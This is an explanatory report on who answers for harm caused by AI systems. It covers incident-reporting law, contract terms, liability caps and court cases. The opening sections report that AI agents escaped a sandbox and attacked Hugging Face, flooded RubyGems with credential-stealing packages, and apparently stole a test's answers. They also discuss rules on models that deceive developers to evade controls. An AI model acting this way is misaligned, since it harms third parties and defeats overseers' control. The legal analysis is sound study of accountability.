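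OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, though it may not have had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) points out that legislators defined a serious incident for AI systems rather than models. It adds that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so a hack that damages none might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

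The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model most responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. Since an indirect contribution is enough to require a report, Bastians and Herbosch think Sol was probably the more natural trigger, and the report then had to cover the internal model as well. On this reading, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office if the internal model had acted alone.

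OpenAI did not formally report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported it, and Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and according to MLex (2026) it is unclear how that applies once a model has escaped from a test and attacked real systems. In late November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

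### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power, to report incidents. A business that only deploys such a model does not have to report. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

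The two laws and a law in Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The definition has four categories, and three require actual harm. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is injured or killed. It must report harm from a "catastrophic risk" only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

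Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met this definition. It injured nobody, and when they wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought it hard to show that one hack with limited damage demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must be reported, even though reports are meant to produce that information.

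The reports can contain very little detail. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. Only the item on internal use concerns deployment conditions, so a developer need not say what tools the model had, which safeguards were on, or whether anyone was watching.

In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. If the sandbox was strong, the escape is mostly evidence about the models' abilities, but if it was weak, the engineers who built it bear more responsibility. A report that met California's minimum requirements could leave a regulator unable to tell how strong the sandbox was.

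| Duty | Who files | What triggers it | What the filer must say about cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A likely link, direct or indirect, to serious harm | Its system's link to the harm, followed by its own investigation | Applies formally, but probably covers no system yet |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | It identifies a serious incident | Nothing specific; it informs the provider and the authorities | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
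| EU, Article 55 and code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The model directly or indirectly led to serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Chain of events, inputs, outputs and failed safeguards, if it signed the code | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | One of four critical safety incidents | A short description, and whether the use was internal | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The same four | Little more than a brief summary | Starts 1 January 2027 |

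None of these laws would have required a report on the Kiro outage. It injured nobody, and a coding agent that manages a cost-tracking service is not a high-risk system.

California may soon require more. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes that developers report every autonomous cyberattack and every case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the state to have the power to demand records, direct a developer to investigate particular questions and examine the systems with outside experts. These powers would probably help attribution more than a longer form would, because the right questions depend on the incident, and nobody drafting a form in 2025 would have thought to ask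 whether agents had stolen the answers to a test they were taking.

### What each filer can see

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so one company had most of the facts. More often the facts are divided between the two, as with the agents that businesses build on HubSpot. The developer has its test results and perhaps a record of the text the model received and produced, but usually only the deployer knows which databases the agent could access, whether an employee was supposed to approve each action, and what happened to the person harmed.

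Two honest reports of the same incident can attribute it to different parties. If an insurer's AI agent pays a fraudulent claim, the developer might report that the model followed the insurer's instructions to approve any claim with a receipt. The insurer might report that the model accepted an obviously fake receipt. Both statements could be true, but a regulator who received only one would be misled about the cause.

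In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They identify seven design choices, including who files reports, who receives them, whether filing is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They argue that a system should take reports from more kinds of people when knowledge of incidents is spread among many parties.

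Collisions between aircraft and wildlife are the clearest example of incidents reported through several channels. By one estimate, US reporting systems capture 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. In a study of one emergency room, healthcare staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients and their families reported some that the staff had not. AI has few comparable reporting systems. Wei and Heim note that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was.

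Adding a second filer doesn't remove the motive to hold things back. Wei and Heim distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant for holding companies to account, and find that few do both, because the prospect of a fine discourages candour. In aviation, the regulator handed its main voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines. The EU has gone less far. The Commission states that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the report still goes to the AI Office, which can investigate the company, so the developer's lawyers will presumably review the root-cause analysis first.

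### Device problems and use problems in medicine

For decades, US law has required both manufacturers and hospitals to report harm involving medical devices. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A hospital must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The regulation lists user error among the ways a device can contribute, so a manufacturer must report a serious injury even if a nurse caused it by pressing the wrong button.

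David Lyell and colleagues used these reports in "More than algorithms" (2023) to study 266 events from 2015 to October 2021 that involved devices with machine learning. They judged whether each problem came from the device or from how people used it, and classed 93% as device problems and 7% as use problems. Of all the events, 16% harmed someone, but use problems were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to cause harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). These figures imply harm in roughly 55% of use problems and 13% of device problems.

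Although 93% of events were labelled "device problems", the label did not usually mean that the algorithm had made a mistake. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of events. These often began while the device was acquiring an image or a signal, before the algorithm had anything to analyse. A regulator who took the 93% figure as a measure of algorithm errors would look for fixes in the wrong place.

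Only about 18 events were use problems, so a few more or fewer injuries would noticeably change their harm rate. A more serious problem is that the law creates some of the difference in harm rates. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, but they have no such duty when someone misuses a working device and no harm follows. The reports therefore include many harmless device problems and leave out most harmless use problems, which makes use problems look more dangerous than they are. The study is good evidence that use problems can injure people, but weak evidence that they are four times as dangerous as device problems.

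Later work found that many reports do not show whether the AI contributed to the problem. In "Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports" (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that 25% described a problem potentially related to the AI and that another 35% lacked enough information to tell. The reports were filed with a regulator, many by companies that could examine the device.

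Boris Babic and colleagues looked at about 950 AI devices in "A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices" (2025) and concluded that the FDA's system was inadequate for judging their safety. One of their concerns is that a device's accuracy can fall when the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data. When this happens, the device has not broken in any ordinary sense and the doctor may have followed every instruction, so the form has no obvious box for the cause.

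## How contracts and terms of use pass responsibility to customers

Databases and incident reports attribute harm after it happens, but a developer and its customer have usually agreed beforehand on part of who is responsible. The developer's standard terms, which the customer accepted when it signed up, set out who has to check the model's work, which uses count as misuse and who bears a loss.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have separate terms for businesses and for individuals. Five clauses matter most for attribution: the disclaimer of accuracy, the duty to check output, the prohibited uses, the cap on damages, and the indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages.

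### Accuracy, checking and misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all decline to promise accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer businesses the service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates these terms to June 2025 in *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, attribute possible errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Google's general terms for US users, dated May 2024, tell people not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice.

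Because of these disclaimers, a false answer is not in itself a breach of contract. If a law firm's research tool invents a court case, the firm can't claim a breach on that basis alone, because no one promised that the cases would be real. OpenAI promised businesses a little more in its May 2025 agreement, since replaced. It warranted that the service would work, in all material respects, as its documentation described, but the warranty covered the software rather than any particular answer.

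AI companies' terms shift responsibility for failures to customers by requiring them to check outputs. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and must warn their own users to verify factual claims. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made businesses "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

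When a contract makes the customer responsible for checking outputs, the developer can nearly always point to something the customer failed to do, because if a bad output did harm, somebody either didn't check it or checked it badly. This is fair enough for a memo that a lawyer was going to read anyway, but less fair for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour, which is more than anyone could sensibly check. People will also judge whether the oversight was "appropriate" when they already know how bad the consequences were.

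Terms of use prohibit some things that ordinary customers are quite likely to do, as well as wrongdoing such as fraud. OpenAI forbids individuals to use output about a person for decisions on credit, jobs, housing or medical care. It also says its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health ...", though the same document sets rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians may use that product if they exercise independent judgment, so a doctor who follows a wrong answer without doing so has broken the rules. Google's December 2024 policy is more permissive and allows automated decisions in areas such as employment and healthcare if a human supervises them.

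Clauses of this kind can put a customer in breach of contract when a model fails. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse a dangerous request, a user makes that request, and the model complies. The request and the compliance both contribute to what happens next, but only the request breaks the contract, because the developer never promised that the model would refuse.

### Caps and indemnities

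A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, whatever caused the loss. OpenAI's current business agreement, in effect since 1 January 2026, still sets the cap at the customer's payments over the past twelve months, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic uses the same formula, as Google Cloud's standard agreement has long done. For individuals, all three companies' terms set a small minimum cap, including Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The lowest business cap is in OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which covers shops that supply OpenAI with product listings.

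| Terms | Date | The most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | January 2026 | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, businesses | June 2025 | 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud, businesses | Long-standing | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services |
| OpenAI, individuals | January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, individuals | October 2025 | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
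| Google, individuals in the US | May 2024 | 12 months' payments or $200, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, merchants | Undated | $1,000 |

The caps also differ in their exceptions. OpenAI's business cap does not apply to "gross negligence or willful misconduct", as quoted by ConductAtlas. Anthropic's cap has no such exception and expressly covers negligence and product liability. However, California law, which governs the contract outside Europe, doesn't let companies cap damages for deliberate harm. Anthropic also excludes all liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data.

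The liability caps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms protect the customer as well as the developer, but they don't apply to indemnities, which favor the developers. Both companies will defend a business customer accused of infringing intellectual property by using their models' outputs. OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. Neither company promises to defend a customer whose AI agent defamed someone or wiped a client's records.

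In return, customers take on broader obligations. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims related to their inputs or to uses that broke its rules. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made customers cover any claim related to an application they had built on its models, even if they had broken no rule. Under the same agreement, a customer that broke the use restrictions also lost its protection against claims for indirect losses. Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it for any breach or "alleged breach" of its terms, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. OpenAI requires this indemnity only from businesses.

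Studies of AI contracts suggest that terms like these are normal. In March 2025, Stanford's CodeX centre published figures from the contract-data company TermScout, which found that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation. Lilian Edwards and colleagues, who examined the terms of 13 generative AI providers in 2023, found that the providers presented themselves much like neutral platforms and passed most of the legal risk to users. Both studies cover standard terms, and large customers can often negotiate better ones.

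### A $2 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler pays a developer $100,000 a year for a model and uses it to run an agent that pays suppliers. The agent sends $2 million to fraudsters who emailed it fake invoices. An arbitrator decides that the developer trained the model carelessly, that a competent model would have spotted the fakes, and that the wholesaler did nothing wrong. If the contract caps the developer's liability at twelve months of fees, the developer owes only $100,000, or 5% of the loss, and the wholesaler bears the other $1.9 million.

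If the arbitrator had blamed each side equally, the developer's share would have been $1 million, but the cap would still have limited its payment to $100,000. The developer's share of the fault affects the payment only if it is below 5%, so neither side has much reason to pay experts to work out how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the agent's permissions. The wholesaler might try to lift OpenAI's cap by proving gross negligence, but that is much harder to prove than carelessness.

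If the stolen money belonged to one of the wholesaler's clients, that client could sue the developer for the full $2 million because it never agreed to a liability cap. The developer could then demand the money back from the wholesaler under the indemnity. OpenAI's May 2025 wording would cover the claim because it concerned the customer's application. Anthropic would have to connect the claim to the wholesaler's inputs or to a forbidden use.

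| Whose loss, and what the arbitrator or court finds | Developer bears | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's; developer entirely at fault | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| Wholesaler's; each half at fault | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| Wholesaler's; the loss counts as indirect | Nothing | $2 million |
| Client's; client sues developer and the indemnity applies | Nothing | $2 million |

The public might never learn about the first three outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, which is usually private, so the editors of an incident database would have no judgment to read.

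### The developers' case

Developers reasonably argue for these terms on the grounds that customers control how a model is used. A developer often can't tell whether a customer's agent is drafting birthday cards or paying invoices, and it charges the same rate either way. The wholesaler knew how much money its agent could move. It could have required a second approval for payments above $5,000 far more easily than the developer could have found every customer with a similar agent and insisted on the same rule.

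Developers would also have to charge for unlimited liability. If one in 1,000 customers like the wholesaler lost $2 million each year, covering the losses in full would cost about $2,000 per customer, or 2% of the annual bill. If one in 20 did, it would cost $100,000 per customer and double the bill. There is no public data on how often such losses happen, so it is hard to say which figure is closer. Either way, customers with harmless uses would subsidise those with dangerous ones. In its terms, Anthropic calls the limits "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that its prices depend on them.

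This argument is strong for losses that depend on permissions and supervision, but weaker for faults in the model itself, which customers cannot inspect or repair and which may affect thousands of them at once. Developers also accept open-ended risk when it helps them sell. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, for example, exempted its indemnity for infringing outputs from any cap. Developers choose their training data, which could justify accepting this particular risk, but they also control the rest of the training.

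In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents act for whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace employees, whose mistakes they answer for, with software whose mistakes they could disown. That rule would protect the wholesaler's clients, but the wholesaler would owe them the full amount and could recover only a year's fees.

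### Misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known use of these terms in court came in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. He killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him explore methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Futurism quotes its argument that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. The company also cited its rules on under-age use and self-harm and the liability limits in its terms, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Denies Liability in Teen Suicide Lawsuit, Citing Misuse of ChatGPT*.

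OpenAI also disputed causation, saying that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both points are relevant to whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. A breach of the terms is not, because a boy who breaks a rule by talking about suicide is no less likely to be influenced by the reply.

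The 100 warnings also support the parents' case to some extent. They show that ChatGPT's safeguards responded to the danger, but also that OpenAI's system could recognise it and still continued the conversation. The parents alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the reply of their lawyer, Jay Edelson, that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". As with the model that complies with a forbidden request, the problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule for users and also trained the model that was supposed to respond safely when they broke it.

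The Raine case still appears to be pending. Many similar lawsuits have followed, and by December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service.

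### Warnings in Georgia and Munich

A warning helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon found that it was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned people about the rest. Third, Walters could not recover damages because he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. The warnings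 supported the first two grounds, but Walters would have lost on the third without them. The ruling ended the case in that court, but it does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

A German court was less receptive to a similar argument in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered "yes" and described dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and its first listed source did not mention the publisher.

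The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is dated 28 May and became news on 12 June. Google's lawyers had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is generally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It attributed the text to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

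Differences in the facts and the claims help explain why the two rulings differ. Riehl had seen several warnings and knew the answer was wrong, whereas the Munich court found that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publisher wanted an order to stop, for which German law requires no fault. Google had also received a complaint in February and had not checked the overview against its sources. Google could put a prominent warning on every overview, but judging by the court's reasoning, that might not be enough.

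Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, which was not yet final when DW published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). A Berlin court decided a related case within days, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the debate as still "emerging". Schneier thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's AI summaries if it stands, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. The estimate assumes every search produces an overview, so the real number must be lower, and most of the errors hurt nobody.

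### Strangers and consumers

Neither Walters nor the publisher was suing as a customer, so no cap or indemnity applied to them. OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters only as evidence of how a reader would have understood the text and of the care OpenAI had taken. Developers need other defences against people who never accepted their terms. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argued that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court can also divide fault among several defendants, regardless of who must ultimately pay under their contracts.

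Consumers accept the terms, but the law can invalidate parts of them. OpenAI acknowledges in its terms that some countries and states forbid limits on liability, and it has separate terms for Europe. British law does not let a business limit its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and EU law treats such clauses as potentially unfair. New EU product liability rules will cover software from 9 December 2026, and companies will not be able to use a contract to avoid them. California generally lets minors void contracts, which could weaken any defence that relies on a 16-year-old's agreement. Some pending bills would restrict these clauses further.

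Businesses get much less of this protection, because courts tend to assume a company can read a contract and shop around. That assumption is doubtful for a small firm choosing among three developers whose liability caps all use the same twelve-month formula.

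## How courts divide a loss between developer, deployer and user

An injured person who never signed any of these contracts can sue the developer, the deployer, the user or all three, and a court must then decide who owes money and how much. Lawyers mostly rely on two old kinds of claim, negligence (careless conduct) and product liability (defective products).

### The steps of a claim

In a negligence claim, the injured person must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. A business normally owes one to its customers, and often to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The injured person must then show that the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.

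In a product claim, the plaintiff must prove a defect instead of a breach, so a careful manufacturer can still be liable. Florida courts, which heard two of the four cases below, use two tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

In both kinds of claim, the court then applies the but-for test to the breach or defect. The injured person has to meet this test only on the balance of probabilities, which means showing a more than 50% chance that the harm would not have happened without the breach or defect. Anyone who shows less recovers nothing.

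The harm must also be a foreseeable result of what the defendant did, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Someone else's later act can relieve the defendant of liability, but usually only if that act was unforeseeable. If a company sells an agent that can delete live databases without asking for confirmation, a user's careless instruction will rarely excuse the company, because that kind of carelessness is foreseeable.

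A court applies these tests to each defendant separately, so it can find that several of them caused the same harm.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The simplest of the four cases was a dispute over a few hundred dollars between a customer and a deployer, Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a refund.

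Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

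Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

People often cite the ruling as proof that deployers are responsible for their chatbots. Its reasoning is persuasive, but it does not bind other courts, and it contains almost nothing about the technical cause. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so nobody established whether a language model had invented the 90-day rule or an employee had loaded an old policy. Rivers did not need to know, because the airline was responsible for everything on its site. If an outside supplier built the chatbot, the case did not examine that supplier's role.

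### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley sued the developer Workday instead of the employers that bought its software to screen job applicants. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He alleges that it discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

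In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's case against Workday continue. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday could therefore be liable as an agent if employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to its software. Lin relied on Mobley's allegations that the software took part in decisions rather than just applying the employers' criteria, and that he received one rejection less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

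Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells employers a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing that it does. The lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination they did not know about, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is a strong argument for holding a developer responsible for faults its customers cannot see. It is weaker if, as Workday later argued, each employer configures the tool differently.

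That argument failed at the next stage. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley to bring his age claims on behalf of other applicants, even though the tools' effects might vary between employers, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law protects job applicants only from deliberate discrimination, the trade publication HR Dive reported. The employment-law writer Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March changed little. The case still appears to be pending, and none of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

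### A chatbot app as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided what the law could cover and made no findings about what had happened.

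The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway treated it as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. She did not extend this to the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is clear enough for a missing age check, but it is much harder to apply to a character's insistence that it is a real person, which is partly a design choice and partly the content of a conversation.

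Google stayed in the case as an alleged supplier. Garcia claimed that engineers had built the underlying model at Google before leaving to found Character Technologies, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Google said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

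Conway noted that Google would not have been a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had published. She also allowed a separate claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, stressing that it had tailored its services to one customer. A developer that sells thousands of businesses access to the same model is in a better position on both points. It could still be liable if the model itself was defective, but no court has said clearly what would make a general-purpose model defective.

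Garcia's suit will probably not provide the answer, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar lawsuits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

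### A dropped phone and a 33% share

Of the four cases, only *Benavides v. Tesla* ended with fault divided by percentage. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

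McGee admitted he had not been looking at the road, but there was also evidence against Tesla. Its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, yet the car let him use it on this one. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. Each was supposed to disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but he could clear it by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm or brake.

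Tesla argued that a distracted driver could have crashed in any car, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that the driver, McGee, might have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom held in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility. Their expert could infer from experience that McGee would probably have paid more attention if he had been steering himself. Bloom also ruled that McGee's carelessness did not automatically excuse Tesla, because an injury can have several proximate causes.

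The inference is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how drivers generally behave. The 23 strikeouts could mean that Autopilot made McGee complacent, or that he was an unusually inattentive driver who would have crashed eventually anyway. A jury could only decide which explanation seemed more likely.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed.

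Business groups support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla should not have to pay for leaving out features that were not yet standard. It adds that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause other collisions. The brief raises a serious objection to the claim that the car should have braked. It is less convincing against the claim that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot works, since the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not operate on unsuitable roads.

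The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last updated in July.

### From percentages to payments

The 67–33 split follows a rule called comparative fault, under which the jury divides 100% of the fault among the responsible parties. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's 33% came to $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, far more than the full value of the losses.

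Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to recover McGee's share from him where the law allowed it. States differ widely, and some mix the two rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering.

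The choice matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose an AI agent causes a $2 million loss, and a jury finds the start-up that developed it 70% at fault and the deployer 30%. The start-up owes $1.4 million but has only $200,000.

| Rule | Start-up pays | Deployer pays | Victim is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $200,000 | $600,000 | A $1.2 million loss |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $1.8 million | No loss |

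Joint and several liability protects the victim at the expense of a deployer that was mostly not to blame, but it gives deployers a reason to check whether their suppliers are careful and insured. The start-up cannot lose more than $200,000 under either rule, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend $500,000 on safety. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

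### The cheapest cost avoider

A loss can also be divided on grounds other than fault. In "The Costs of Accidents" (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to act before the next accident.

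Suppose 400 companies use the same coding agent, and each has a 2% chance per year that the agent will delete a live database, at a cost of $500,000. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per company, or $4 million in total. Each company could prevent the deletions by having an employee approve risky commands, which would cost $6,000 a year in staff time. The developer could prevent them by retraining and retesting the model, for $1 million a year.

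The developer's fix costs $1 million and protects all 400 customers, which is $2,500 per customer, compared with $6,000 for each customer to prevent the loss. The fix is cheaper overall if the developer has more than 166 customers. In a lawsuit over one deletion, however, the customer looks like the cheapest cost avoider, because $6,000 is much less than $1 million.

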